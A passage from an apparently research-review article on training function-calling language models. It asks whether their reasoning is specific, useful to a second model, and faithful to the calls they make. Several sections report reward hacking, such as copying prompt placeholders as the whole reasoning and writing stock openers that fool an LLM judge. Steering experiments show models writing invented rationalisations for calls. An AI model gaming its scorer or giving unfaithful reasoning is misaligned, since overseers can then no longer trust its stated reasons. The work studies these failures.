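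Filtering may not carry over either. Liu and colleagues updated the model on only the subset of rollouts with the greatest reward variance for each request. On single-turn calls, this didn't work very well and sometimes made performance worse. However, they were trying to save computation and didn't measure input dependence. They also selected rollouts within each request, while the filter in *RAGEN-2* selects whole requests.

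### Entropy in the reasoning and in the call

Liu and colleagues also tracked the entropy of the reasoning tokens and the call tokens separately during the same single-turn training of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The entropy of the reasoning rose slightly at first and then fell. The entropy of the call spiked briefly and then settled, and they interpret the spike as a short period of exploring different calls. The reasoning had much higher entropy than the call throughout training.

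That gap is unsurprising, because a model can phrase a thought in many ways but has to write a call in a fixed format. Averaging entropy over the whole output can hide the gap. Suppose the reasoning has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5 and the call has 30 tokens with an average of 0.1. The average for the whole output is then about 0.41. Most of that comes from the reasoning, so a change in the call's entropy would barely affect it.

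The falling entropy of the reasoning could mean that the model settled on one specific way to explain each call, which would be compression, or on the same few sentences for every call, which would be low-entropy collapse. The curves don't show which happened because they don't compare the reasoning across requests. The drop doesn't look like template collapse, in which the wording stays varied.

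*Reasoning through Exploration*, which added an entropy term to the advantage, plotted the entropy of Qwen3-4B's whole output. Entropy fell and then levelled off with ordinary GRPO. With the entropy term, it rose again after the initial fall, and function-calling accuracy was higher. The extra variety may have included better reasoning about each request, but these curves can't show whether it did.

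### Placeholders copied from the prompt

The clearest example of generic reasoning comes from models trained to read several proposed answers to a question and give a final one. In *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained base versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to do this, using GRPO on maths problems. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.05, regardless of what the reasoning contained.

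The prompt asked the model to assess each proposed answer and illustrated the format with the words "reasoning process here" between think tags. After training, the models often copied those words as their entire reasoning and then gave an answer. Response length dropped quickly at all three model sizes.

In one printed example, the model had to work out how much profit someone made by buying a house for $80,000, spending $50,000 on repairs and raising its value by 150 percent. The model wrote the placeholder and answered 195,000. One of the proposed answers had applied the 150 percent increase to the combined cost of $130,000, which gives the same figure. The model may have copied the number from that answer, but its reasoning doesn't show whether it did.

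Copying was usually enough for this task. The 3-billion-parameter model correctly answered 93.3 percent of questions on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. For 87.7 percent of all questions, it did so by repeating a correct answer already in the prompt. Qi and colleagues suspect that having several proposed solutions made detailed reasoning less useful. The same could happen in function calling when the request already contains the exact argument values.

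Their training included a KL penalty, so this example doesn't rule out the explanation in *RAGEN-2*, but it does show that an answer-only reward can leave a model with reasoning unconnected to the question. When Qi and colleagues used SFT on explanations written by GPT-4.1 Nano before applying the same reward, the models kept writing readable reasoning, though accuracy was 1 to 2 percentage points lower.

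Function-calling prompts contain similar placeholders. The prompt in *Reasoning through Exploration* has the same three words between its think tags, and the one in ToolRL has "Your thoughts and reasoning". Neither paper reports that its models copied these placeholders, but a model that did would still receive the full reward in either paper if its output had the tags and a correct call.

### Phrases copied from a teacher

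SFT can also produce stock phrases, such as the "but wait" that Qian and colleagues found in their SFT model's reasoning. Readers can learn little about the request from such a phrase, since it would fit into almost any line of reasoning.

This is a single example, and a common phrase is empty only if nothing specific follows it. In the maths experiments by Zhu and colleagues, phrases such as "wait" became much more common as accuracy rose.

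*Reasoning through Exploration* comes closest to counting repeated phrases in a function-calling model. In 100 randomly chosen BFCL items, over 20 percent of its trained model's reasoning tokens belonged to recurring passages that checked the arguments' structure or verified the final call. The model trained with ordinary GRPO didn't write such passages.

The paper presents these passages as a better way of thinking, and the accuracy results are consistent with that. But the count doesn't separate stock wording from the details specific to each call. "Check the currency: the tool needs a three-letter code, so EUR" and "Let me verify that all parameters are correct" would both count as checks, although the second could be written before any call.

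## Whether the reasoning helps produce the right call

Reasoning can be specific to a request without helping the model make the right call. Cheng and colleagues tested whether it helps by giving the reasoning of trained models to a second model and checking whether that model then made better calls. After training with a call reward, one of three models wrote much less useful reasoning, another wrote somewhat more useful reasoning, and the third hardly changed.

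### Usefulness before and after training

The usefulness score is how much the reasoning raises the success rate of the second model, the student. The student is Llama-3.2-3B after extra fine-tuning meant to make its reasoning more faithful. It makes five attempts per text, so reasoning that turns one success into a failure lowers the score by 0.2. The table gives average scores on BFCL.

| Model | Training | Overall | Non-live calls | Live calls | Irrelevance items |
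|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.26 | +0.17 |
| | SFT | −0.13 | −0.31 | −0.25 | +0.18 |
| | All-or-nothing reward | −0.15 | −0.31 | −0.22 | +0.09 |
| | ToolRL reward | −0.14 | −0.16 | −0.06 | −0.18 |
| | R2IF | −0.03 | −0.16 | −0.05 | +0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | −0.07 | −0.21 | −0.09 | +0.09 |
| | SFT | −0.08 | −0.12 | −0.02 | −0.09 |
| | All-or-nothing reward | −0.22 | −0.57 | −0.33 | +0.24 |
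| | ToolRL reward | −0.23 | −0.60 | −0.32 | +0.22 |
| | R2IF | +0.02 | −0.11 | −0.03 | +0.18 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | −0.20 | −0.42 | −0.27 | +0.09 |
| | SFT | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| | All-or-nothing reward | −0.12 | −0.30 | −0.21 | +0.14 |
| | ToolRL reward | −0.18 | −0.43 | −0.30 | +0.20 |
| | R2IF | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.07 | +0.14 |

The overall score is the plain average of the other three columns, apart from rounding, so it can hide large changes. With the ToolRL reward, Qwen2.5-1.5B's reasoning became more useful for requests that need a call and much less useful for requests that need a refusal, though its overall score appears unaffected. Llama's small overall gain from the ToolRL reward came entirely from refusals.

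Among requests that need a call, usefulness rose in three of the six runs with a call reward and fell in the other three, though one rise and one fall were tiny. A call reward evidently doesn't consistently raise or lower usefulness, at least in models this small.

The large drop for Qwen2.5-3B is harder to dismiss. With the all-or-nothing reward, the score on non-live calls fell from −0.21 to −0.57, while the model's own accuracy on them stayed at about 31 percent. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning had become shallow.

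Another possibility is that the trained model more often reasoned that no tool fitted. This would mislead the student when a call was needed and help it when a refusal was needed, and the reasoning's usefulness on the irrelevance items did rise from +0.09 to +0.24. The trained model got 99 percent of those items right but fewer than a third of the non-live calls. A count of the student's refusals would help settle this, but the paper doesn't give one.

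### What a negative score means

Almost all the scores for requests that need a call are negative, even before training. Because of the baseline, it is doubtful that these scores show the reasoning does more harm than good.

On ACEBench's single-turn items, the scores run from −0.65 to −0.75. A score of −0.75 is possible only if the student succeeded at least 75 percent of the time without the supplied reasoning, but the best trained model in the paper got 57.5 percent of these items right. Cheng and colleagues don't report the student's baseline or explain why it is so high.

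They also don't state whether the student wrote its own reasoning in the baseline condition. If it did, a negative score means the supplied reasoning was worse than the student's own, not that it was worse than no reasoning. Comparisons between models are safer, because all the models share the same baseline for a given set of requests.

### Whether reasoning helps the model that writes it

The usefulness score can't show whether a model's reasoning helps that model. Qi tested this in models without call-reward training. Brief reasoning helped a good deal, but it was often unnecessary. Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 167 of the 200 tasks with at least one reasoning budget, and it solved 88 of those with no reasoning. Qi also tried to predict which tasks would benefit, using the model's uncertainty about the function name before it reasoned. No rule based on this uncertainty did better than always allowing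 32 tokens of reasoning.

*ToolSearcher* addresses the question more directly, because it trained models both with and without reasoning before each search for tools. It rewarded the models for the search and the final selection, not for the reasoning.

| Model | Reasoning before each search | F1 | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 0.513 | 27.8% |
| | Yes | 0.462 | 22.6% |
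| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | No | 0.531 | 31.6% |
| | Yes | 0.496 | 33.1% |

Reasoning lowered F1 for both models, although it made Qwen3-4B slightly more likely to select exactly the right set of tools. According to the paper, the reasoning often paraphrased the request instead of planning the search. The models only selected tools, so the experiment can't show whether reasoning would have helped them choose arguments for the calls.

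The kind of reasoning a model writes may matter more than whether it reasons at all. In *D-CORE*, Qwen3 models did better on parallel calls and irrelevance items when thinking was on. On multi-turn tasks, Qwen3-8B wrote a lot of reflection but rarely broke the task into parts, and long, repetitive reasoning was associated with failure. Prompting the model to split the task into steps improved its accuracy. *Ada-RS* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to think selectively, and it kept its tool-call accuracy while thinking far less often.

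Even when the reasoning helps, it may not fully determine which call the model makes. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) held fixed the reasoning a model wrote before its first tool call and sampled 16 continuations. The resulting calls had different purposes.

### R2IF's two rewards for reasoning

R2IF adds two rewards for the reasoning to an all-or-nothing call reward:

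$$R = 3R_{\text{call}} + R_{\text{useful}} + R_{\text{SMV}}$$

$R_{\text{useful}}$ is the usefulness score of the rollout's reasoning. The student's baseline is the same for every rollout in a group, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the baseline does not affect the advantages. Training therefore reinforces reasoning after which the student succeeds more often.

$R_{\text{SMV}}$ is about individual arguments. The letters stand for specification (what the tool requires), modification (how the user's words must change) and value. For argument $p$, the score is

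$$r_{\text{SMV}}(p) = \frac{r_{\text{spec}}(p) + r_{\text{mod}}(p) + r_{\text{val}}(p)}{3}$$

A language model prepares a reference specification and modification for each argument in the training data. The reward's first two terms measure how similar the trained model's comment on the argument is to those references, counting any similarity below a threshold as zero. The reward averages these similarities over the arguments of each call that exactly matches the reference call. For requests that need a refusal, it compares the reasoning with a prepared explanation of why no tool fits.

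For the currency request, the reference specification might be "three-letter code" and the modification "change euros to EUR". Suppose a model comments that the tool needs a three-letter code, so euros becomes EUR, and the comment's similarities to these references are 0.8 and 0.7 respectively. The currency argument then scores (0.8 + 0.7 + 1)/3 = 0.83. The amount needs no conversion and scores 0.33, so the average is 0.58. With only vague comments, both arguments would score 0.33.

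Suppose also that the student succeeds in two of five attempts without the reasoning, four of five with the specific reasoning and two of five with the vague reasoning. If both calls are correct, the total rewards are

$$3 + 0.4 + 0.58 = 3.98 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 3 + 0 + 0.33 = 3.33$$

R2IF therefore reinforces the specific reasoning and still ranks every correct call above every wrong one, because a wrong single call gets at most 1 point and a correct one with arguments gets at least 2.33.

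The value term checks only that the argument appears in the call, which is always true when the call matches the reference, so it doesn't evaluate the reasoning. For the specification term, the reference specifications are phrases copied from the tool's description, which the model can see in its prompt. The model could earn this part of the reward by copying the phrase, whether or not the phrase influenced the call.

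### R2IF's effect on accuracy

R2IF had the highest accuracy in seven of eight comparisons, usually by a small margin. The table compares it with the better of the two call rewards in each case.

| Model | BFCL, best call reward | BFCL, R2IF | ACEBench, best call reward | ACEBench, R2IF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.7% | 54.4% | 55.4% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56.7% | 57.7% | 61.8% | 62.2% |
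| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.6% | 72.1% | 76.3% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.3% | 72.2% | 69.8% | 72.9% |

The only large gain was Llama's on BFCL, where accuracy rose from 66.26 percent with the ToolRL reward to 72.21 percent with R2IF. Most of the gain came from live requests. R2IF's reasoning was also longer, averaging 163 tokens against 92, so rewarding content avoided the drop in accuracy seen when the Qwen models were rewarded for length alone.

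Cheng and colleagues then removed one part of the method at a time:

| Version | Llama-3.2-3B, BFCL | Llama-3.2-3B, ACEBench | Qwen2.5-7B, BFCL | Qwen2.5-7B, ACEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full R2IF | 72.2% | 72.9% | 72.1% | 77.2% |
| No SMV reward | 69.3% | 72.4% | 72.0% | 76.9% |
| No usefulness reward | 68.4% | 70.6% | 71.8% | 76.6% |
| No SFT before GRPO | 66.0% | 67.3% | 68.9% | 74.9% |

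Both rewards appear to help Llama, but removing either one barely affects Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the initial SFT lowers scores the most in all four columns. Without it, R2IF scores no higher on BFCL than the ToolRL reward with Llama, and lower than both call rewards with Qwen2.5-7B. The call-reward models may not have started from SFT, so some of R2IF's advantage may come from imitating GPT-4o rather than from the rewards for reasoning.

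In a cleaner test of the rewards, Cheng and colleagues replaced R2IF's call reward with ToolRL's. Compared with ToolRL alone, accuracy rose by 5.7 points for Qwen2.5-3B on BFCL and by 8.3 points for Llama on ACEBench. Cheng and colleagues call the gains consistent, but accuracy changed by half a point or less in the other two comparisons.

### Does R2IF make the reasoning more useful?

R2IF has the best overall usefulness score for all three models in the BFCL table. Cheng and colleagues also say the score is positive for a 7B model, but their table has no 7B results.

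R2IF trains the model on this same score, so the improvement is weaker evidence than it looks. The student is a single 3-billion-parameter model, and the policy could learn phrases that help this student without helping other readers. Cheng and colleagues tried two small Qwen models as students, but these almost never made a call and succeeded on fewer than 1 percent of the requests that needed one. Changing how they sampled from the Llama student had little effect on the ranking of the texts (rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.94). The score is therefore stable for that student, but this test doesn't show whether the ranking would be similar with another.

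SFT also accounts for much of the difference between R2IF and the call rewards. For Qwen2.5-3B, the scores on requests that need a call are nearly the same after SFT (−0.12 and −0.02) as after R2IF (−0.11 and −0.03). R2IF's better overall score comes from the irrelevance items. For Llama, R2IF did raise the score on live calls beyond SFT, from −0.07 to +0.07, the only positive score in the table for requests that need a call.

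A second model given the reasoning may also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the reasoning's quality. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a weaker model growing portions of another model's reasoning. On competition maths, when the weaker model had to answer immediately, 94.5 percent of its first correct answers came only once the text had stated the answer. When it could continue reasoning, 88 percent came before the text stated the answer. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, 64 percent came before that point even when the model had to answer immediately, and much of that success probably reflected what it already knew.

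In function calling, the reasoning often contains the argument values, so the student may only have to copy them. Reasoning such as "Amount 250, code EUR" could earn a high usefulness score without explaining where "EUR" came from. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) uses a similar reward outside function calling, but cuts the reasoning off at a random point between 30 and 90 percent of its length and then has a second model continue it. This makes it harder to earn the reward by stating the answer at the end.

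Cheng and colleagues also asked eight people to rate the reasoning of four versions of Llama-3.2-3B, with five tasks per person. The version trained with their method, R2IF, averaged 4.78 for faithfulness, compared with 2.78 for the untrained model, 2.65 for the ToolRL reward and 2.28 for the all-or-nothing reward. R2IF also scored highest for predictability, comprehensibility and interpretability, and its advantages were statistically significant.

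These ratings are good evidence that people found the reasoning clearer, at least on a handful of tasks. But raters can judge only whether the reasoning appears faithful, meaning that it explains each argument and agrees with the call. Finding out whether it determined the call requires experiments on the text or evidence from inside the model.

### AWPO's conditional use of a judge

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AWPO*, used a large language model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, to score the reasoning from 0 to 1 by comparing it with reference reasoning and the correct calls. Choosing the right tools and setting the right parameters make up 55 percent of the rubric, so much of the score depends on whether the reasoning states the correct call.

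Adding this score to the call reward is the simplest method, but it can cause trouble, as the example below shows. The example uses invented judge scores and AWPO's version of the ToolRL reward, which has a maximum of 2.

| Currency in the call | Reasoning | Call reward | Judge's score | Advantage, call reward only | Advantage, simple addition | Advantage, AWPO's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
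| "EUR" | Specific and correct | 2 | 1.00 | +1 | +1.41 | +1.31 |
| "EUR" | Vague | 2 | 0.50 | +1 | 0 | +0.26 |
| "euros" | Sound plan, wrong code | 1.75 | 0.75 | −1 | 0 | −0.26 |
| "euros" | Vague | 1.75 | 0.25 | −1 | −1.41 | −1.31 |

With simple addition, a correct call with vague reasoning does no better than a wrong call with a sound plan. AWPO instead combines the advantages from the call reward alone and from the sum of both rewards:

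$$A = (1-w)A_{\text{call}} + wA_{\text{sum}}, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_{\text{sum}}}{\sigma_{\text{call}} + \sigma_{\text{sum}}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each reward within the group. In the example, $w$ is 0.74, and the correct call with vague reasoning again ranks above the wrong call.

AWPO sets $w$ to zero if the group's average call reward has reached its maximum, or if $w$ exceeds a preset cap. The judge therefore has no influence when every call in a group is correct, whereas R2IF can still train the model on the reasoning in such a group. Lin and colleagues say they want to use the judge when call rewards barely differ, but when those rewards are identical, $w$ is close to 1, so any cap below that value switches the judge off.

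AWPO also gives more weight to requests of medium difficulty and adjusts GRPO's clipping range. The simple-addition runs kept both changes. The table shows overall BFCL accuracy.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B-2507 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 66.3% | 71.6% |
| ToolRL reward | 56.8% | 68.2% | 70.4% |
| Judge's score simply added | 56.9% | 68.1% | 71.5% |
| AWPO | 57.6% | 69.4% | 73.2% |

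Simple addition made almost no difference for two of the models. For the third, it roughly undid the damage from the ToolRL reward. The same happened on multi-turn tasks, where accuracy was 48.0 percent before training, 41.6 percent with the ToolRL reward, 48.1 percent with simple addition and 52.1 percent with AWPO.

This still doesn't show that judging the reasoning caused the improvement. When Lin and colleagues kept the judge but removed the extra weight for medium-difficulty requests, overall accuracy fell to 57.3, 68.1 and 70.1 percent, close to the ToolRL results. They didn't test the extra weight without the judge, so the weighting may account for much of AWPO's gain.

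### Reasoning that satisfies the scorer

A reward for reasoning text reinforces whatever the scorer rates highly. If copying a tool description, stating the argument values or using phrases that a judge scores highly gets the same reward as working out the call, GRPO treats them the same. The reasoning may then look better without making the call more likely to be correct.

This has happened outside function calling. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a model trained against a judge learned to write little more than openers such as "Thought process:", which the judge kept rewarding. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a change with no real content that raised the pass rate for reasoning from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that models trained on maths often add correct but unnecessary steps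 to exploit a reward model, without getting more answers right.

No study seems to have shown directly that the reasoning helps a model produce the right function call. R2IF and AWPO both improved accuracy in most comparisons, so their models can't have learned only to write reasoning that scores well. But the call reward could have improved accuracy while the reasoning separately adapted to its own reward. Experimenters could test this by checking whether R2IF's reasoning also helps a student model from another family, and whether the gain remains after they delete phrases copied from the tool description.

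Some designs reduce the risk. R2IF gives SMV credit only for calls that match the reference, and the survey describes a similar condition in Posterior-GRPO, which rewards reasoning about code only if the code runs correctly. Under either condition, an empty explanation can still earn credit if the result is good. *AgentTune* (2026) varies the judge's prompt at random so that a model can't adapt to a single wording, and recommends using judges mainly for evaluation instead of training.

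Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, use a reward model that scores an agent's reasoning and writes a critique of it. The critique gives the agent more information than a score alone and can help it revise its work, but the critique and the score both depend on the reward model's judgement. By contrast, *DeepTool* (2026) scores only the action, so that the model can try different ways of reasoning. The model then has no incentive to write reasoning that a judge would score highly, but its reasoning is trained only indirectly, as in ToolRL and Tool-N1.

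## Whether the reasoning states why the call was chosen

Even when a model's reasoning agrees with its call, the model might have made the same call without it.

Researchers can test whether the reasoning states why a model chose a call by examining the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. If they can predict the call from the activations before the model has written any reasoning, the reasoning may have come too late to affect it. They can also alter the activations, then check whether the call changes and how the reasoning explains the change. Or they can edit or delete the reasoning. If the model makes the same call however they change the reasoning, the reasoning didn't determine the call.

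Most published tests cover only whether a model makes a call at all, which is a much simpler decision than choosing the function and its arguments.

### Predicting the decision before the reasoning

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of requests. The first, Nvidia's When2Call benchmark, mixes requests that need a tool with ones that the model should answer directly, turn down or ask about. The second combines BFCL's irrelevance items with simple items that need a call.

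They recorded each model's activations just before its first reasoning token. They then trained a linear probe, a classifier based on a weighted sum of the activations, to predict whether the model would make a call.

They measured the probe's success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the probe scores a random request that led to a call higher than a random request that didn't. Suppose the probe gives scores of 0.9 and 0.6 to two requests that led to calls, and 0.7 and 0.2 to two that didn't. The request that led to a call scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

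The probes scored above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and request set, and above 0.90 in the fourth. Their predictions got worse about 5 percent of the way into the reasoning, then became almost perfect by the end. For more than 80 percent of requests, the prediction before the reasoning matched the prediction at the end. For the rest, either the early prediction was wrong about the model's leaning or the reasoning changed the decision.

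These scores are less conclusive than they look, because a probe could do very well just by detecting whether any tool suits the request. Suppose a model receives 200 requests. A suitable tool exists for 90 of them, and the model calls it every time. It also makes unnecessary calls on 10 of the other 110. A probe that detects only suitability ranks 90 percent of the calls above every refusal and ties on the other 10 percent, so its AUROC is

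$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95$$

Yet this probe does not predict which of the 110 unsuitable requests will lead to a call. It detects a fact about the request that the model would need to represent even if it had not yet decided anything.

### Steering the decision

To test whether the early signal affects the decision, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the models. They averaged the activations before reasoning over requests that led to a call ($\mu_+$) and over those that didn't ($\mu_-$), and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations $h$:

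$$h' = h + \alpha(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards making a call and a negative one pushes it away. The table shows how many decisions changed out of 100 requests in each case, at the strongest setting.

| Model | Requests | Calls removed | Calls added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, without reasoning | When2Call | 18% | 29% |
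| | BFCL | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, with reasoning | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 7 to 79 percent. As a control, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered with a direction of similar size that separates true from false answers to logic questions. Steering with this direction changed no decisions in any setting, so the effect doesn't come from disturbing the activations in general.

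This is good evidence that the direction influences whether the model makes a call. It is weaker evidence that the model decides before it reasons, because the steering continued while the model wrote its output and could have affected the reasoning, the final decision or both.

Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer when it reasoned first, which suggests that the reasoning affected its decision. The steered text may have helped change the decision, or the longer output may just have given the steering more tokens to act on.

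Steering also seems to have worked best on decisions that were still fairly open. When Esakkiraja and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B towards a call on When2Call, the requests whose outcome changed had averaged 420 tokens of reasoning before steering, compared with 158 for those whose outcome stayed the same. Requests whose outcome changed also had longer reasoning in the other seven combinations of model, benchmark and steering direction, though in one the difference was tiny.

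### How the reasoning accounts for a steered decision

In one example, the user asks Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark", and the only tool available changes the volume. Without steering, the model reasons that it has no way to play a song and declines the request. With steering, it identifies the same problem, but then suggests that the user may want the volume function and sets the volume to 100.

Another user asks for a unisex salon in Pleasanton. The model normally calls the provider-search function here, and the probe put the probability of a call at 0.9992. When steered away from a call, the model writes that the tool's description gives "New York, NY" as an example city, treats the missing state in the user's request as a problem, and requests more information. A reader would probably take this reasoning for ordinary caution.

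Esakkiraja and colleagues used two language models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as judges to compare each steered response with the original and assign it to one of six categories. The table combines the changed decisions from both models and both benchmarks, counting only the about 70 percent on which the judges agreed.

| Category | What the steered response did | Calls added | Calls removed |
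|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulated support | Invented facts, argument values or user intentions | 108 | 4 |
| Constraint override | Acknowledged an obstacle, then dismissed it | 48 | 0 |
| Inflated deliberation | Hedged or re-evaluated much more | 0 | 29 |
| Decision instability | Argued one way, then switched | 4 | 32 |
| Seamless divergence | Argued fluently for the new decision | 1 | 23 |
| No meaningful difference | Reasoned much as before | 0 | 0 |

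When steering added a call, the reasoning almost always contained invented support for the call or dismissed an objection to it. Hesitation and changes of course were more common when steering removed a call. The judges knew which response was steered and in which direction, which may have influenced the categories they chose. Invented support and dismissed objections are also hard to avoid when no tool fits, since there is no good argument for the call.

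Esakkiraja and colleagues describe this reasoning as rationalization after the fact, which would mean that the steering determined the call and the model wrote the reasoning only to justify it. But the steering might instead have made the volume function seem relevant while the model was reasoning, so that the model wrote a bad argument and made the call because of it. In that case the reasoning would be wrong but at least partly faithful.

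Esakkiraja and colleagues didn't test whether the steered reasoning leads the unsteered model to make the same call, which could separate these explanations. If the unsteered model also sets the volume to 100 when given that reasoning, the text is enough to produce the call. If it refuses, the steering must have also affected the decision in some other way.

### Knowing that a tool is needed

A model can also represent that it needs a tool without calling one. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six Qwen and Llama models tasks from easy sums to problems they could almost never solve unaided. They labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed it without one. A linear probe on the activations at the end of the prompt predicted this label with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. The scores stayed between 0.83 and 0.96 within each difficulty level,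 so the probe wasn't just separating easy tasks from hard ones.

The models' behaviour followed this signal poorly. By default they called tools even on easy tasks. When Sun and colleagues told them to reason first about whether they needed a tool, the two Llama models often wrote that they would call one and then produced no valid call. Accuracy fell from 79.5 to 31.2 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 83.1 to 47.9 percent for Llama-3.3-70B. The action did not match the stated plan, although the plan may have been genuine and the model may have failed to format the call correctly.

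Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, measured how often models call a tool they don't need or don't call one they need. They had two Qwen3 and two Llama models answer each question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary if the model got any of the ten wrong. The models then answered with a calculator or a search tool available. Their tool use didn't match their need on 26.5 to 54.0 percent of arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8 percent of factual questions.

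On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B made an unnecessary call on 38 percent of problems and skipped a necessary one on only 3.5 percent. Llama-3.2-3B skipped a necessary call on 39 percent. The strict definition of a necessary call inflates the count of skipped calls, since a model that gets nine of ten attempts right without a call might reasonably answer on its own.

Linear probes could often detect both the need for a tool and the coming action. But in the later layers, at the last token of the prompt, the two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular. Cheng, Fan and colleagues traced most of the mismatch between need and action to the step from recognising the need to acting on it.

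This matters for faithfulness because "the numbers are too large, so I need the calculator" can accurately describe the model's abilities without being why it made the call. The perpendicular directions suggest that the need had little influence at that point, but they don't prove it, because earlier layers may already have used the information about need to shape the decision.

### Evidence that the decision forms during the reasoning

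Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, tried to predict unnecessary calls using only requests for which no suitable tool was available, so a probe could not succeed merely by detecting whether a suitable tool was available. With reasoning turned off, their probe predicted Qwen3-4B's unnecessary calls almost perfectly from the end of the prompt (AUROC 0.994), but the AUROC at the same point was only 0.609 with reasoning turned on.

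They also report average precision, which is more informative when failures are rare. To calculate it, they rank the requests by the probe's score, find the share of failures among the requests down to and including each true failure, and average those shares. If the only two failures rank first and fourth, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. A random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the overall share of failures. The table shows average precision with reasoning turned on.

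| Model | Unnecessary calls, end of prompt | Unnecessary calls, end of reasoning | Missed calls, end of prompt | Missed calls, end of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.907 | 1.00 | 0.812 | 0.991 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.083 | 0.676 | 0.831 | 0.948 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.415 | 0.674 | 0.917 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.667 | 1.00 | 0.933 | 1.00 |

For Qwen3-4B, the activations before reasoning were of very little use in predicting which requests would lead to an unnecessary call, although Esakkiraja and colleagues predicted the same model's decisions very well. Both results can be correct, because the easy cases in a mixed set can raise the AUROC greatly.

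But Qwen3-4B is the extreme case. The smallest model's unnecessary calls were already predictable from the prompt, as were all four models' missed calls. Reasoning also made unnecessary calls very rare. With a neutral prompt, it cut Qwen3-4B's rate from 29.7 to 0.7 percent, so that model's scores are probably based on very few failures. For Qwen3-8B, the AUROC for unnecessary calls fell from 0.927 at the prompt to 0.743 at the end of the reasoning, while average precision rose.

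*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) found a clearer case of a late decision in a related task, where Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and decided whether to speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 from a classifier that saw only the conversation's text. The probe's AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, then reached 0.976 at the end.

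By the end of the reasoning, the model may already have written that it should stay silent, and the probe could be detecting that sentence, so a high score there doesn't show that the reasoning caused the decision. The low scores earlier are more informative, though a linear probe can miss a decision that the activations represent nonlinearly. Mendi and Bent found a modest early signal when they used complete conversations instead of short reconstructed ones.

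They also fine-tuned the same model to give its decision immediately, without reasoning. A probe could then predict the decision from the prompt with an AUROC of 0.997. How early a model decides evidently depends on both the task and how the model has learned to respond.

### Editing or replacing the reasoning

Mendi and Bent also edited Qwen3-8B's reasoning. 27.7 percent of the model's decisions changed when they cut the reasoning off halfway, and 40.3 percent changed when they replaced it with neutral filler of the same length.

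The gap of 12.6 percentage points between the two conditions is the best measure here of how much the decision depends on the content of the reasoning. It shows how much the content of the first half kept the model to its original decision, and it is statistically reliable but modest. Neither number alone is a fair measure, because this model chooses to speak almost every time it lacks proper reasoning, and nearly all the changes went in that direction.

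For tool use, the closest evidence comes from an experiment by Sun and colleagues. They used their probe to decide whether a task needed a tool, then started the model's response with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool" and let the model continue. This reduced tool calls by 38 percent across the models they tested and lowered accuracy by only 1.7 percent.

A sentence at the start of the output can change whether a model calls a tool. The sentences a model writes for itself may not have the same influence, because the model may already favor one choice before it writes them. R2IF's usefulness score has a similar limitation, because it measures how the text affects a second model.

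### Choosing the function and its arguments

For the currency request, a model may be certain to make some call before it reasons but still need the reasoning to work out that "euros" should become "EUR". Evidence about how the model decides to make a call is therefore of little use for judging how it chooses the call's arguments.

Steering experiments by Ke and colleagues support this distinction. Without steering, Qwen3-4B with reasoning turned off made a call on 53.4 percent of requests that came with no tools. Steering could lower that rate to zero or raise it to 88.6 percent. But attempts to steer whether the arguments were correct had no effect in either direction. Probes could detect wrong arguments fairly well (AUROC 0.86 to 0.90), but they used activations taken after the model had started writing the call.

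Ke and colleagues also found that a model doesn't necessarily use a signal that a probe can read. Altering the neurons their probe relied on most had no more effect than altering control neurons. They could steer the model only when they chose neurons by how much each contributed to its internal computation. So even if a probe predicted "EUR" before the reasoning, the model might not have relied on that information.

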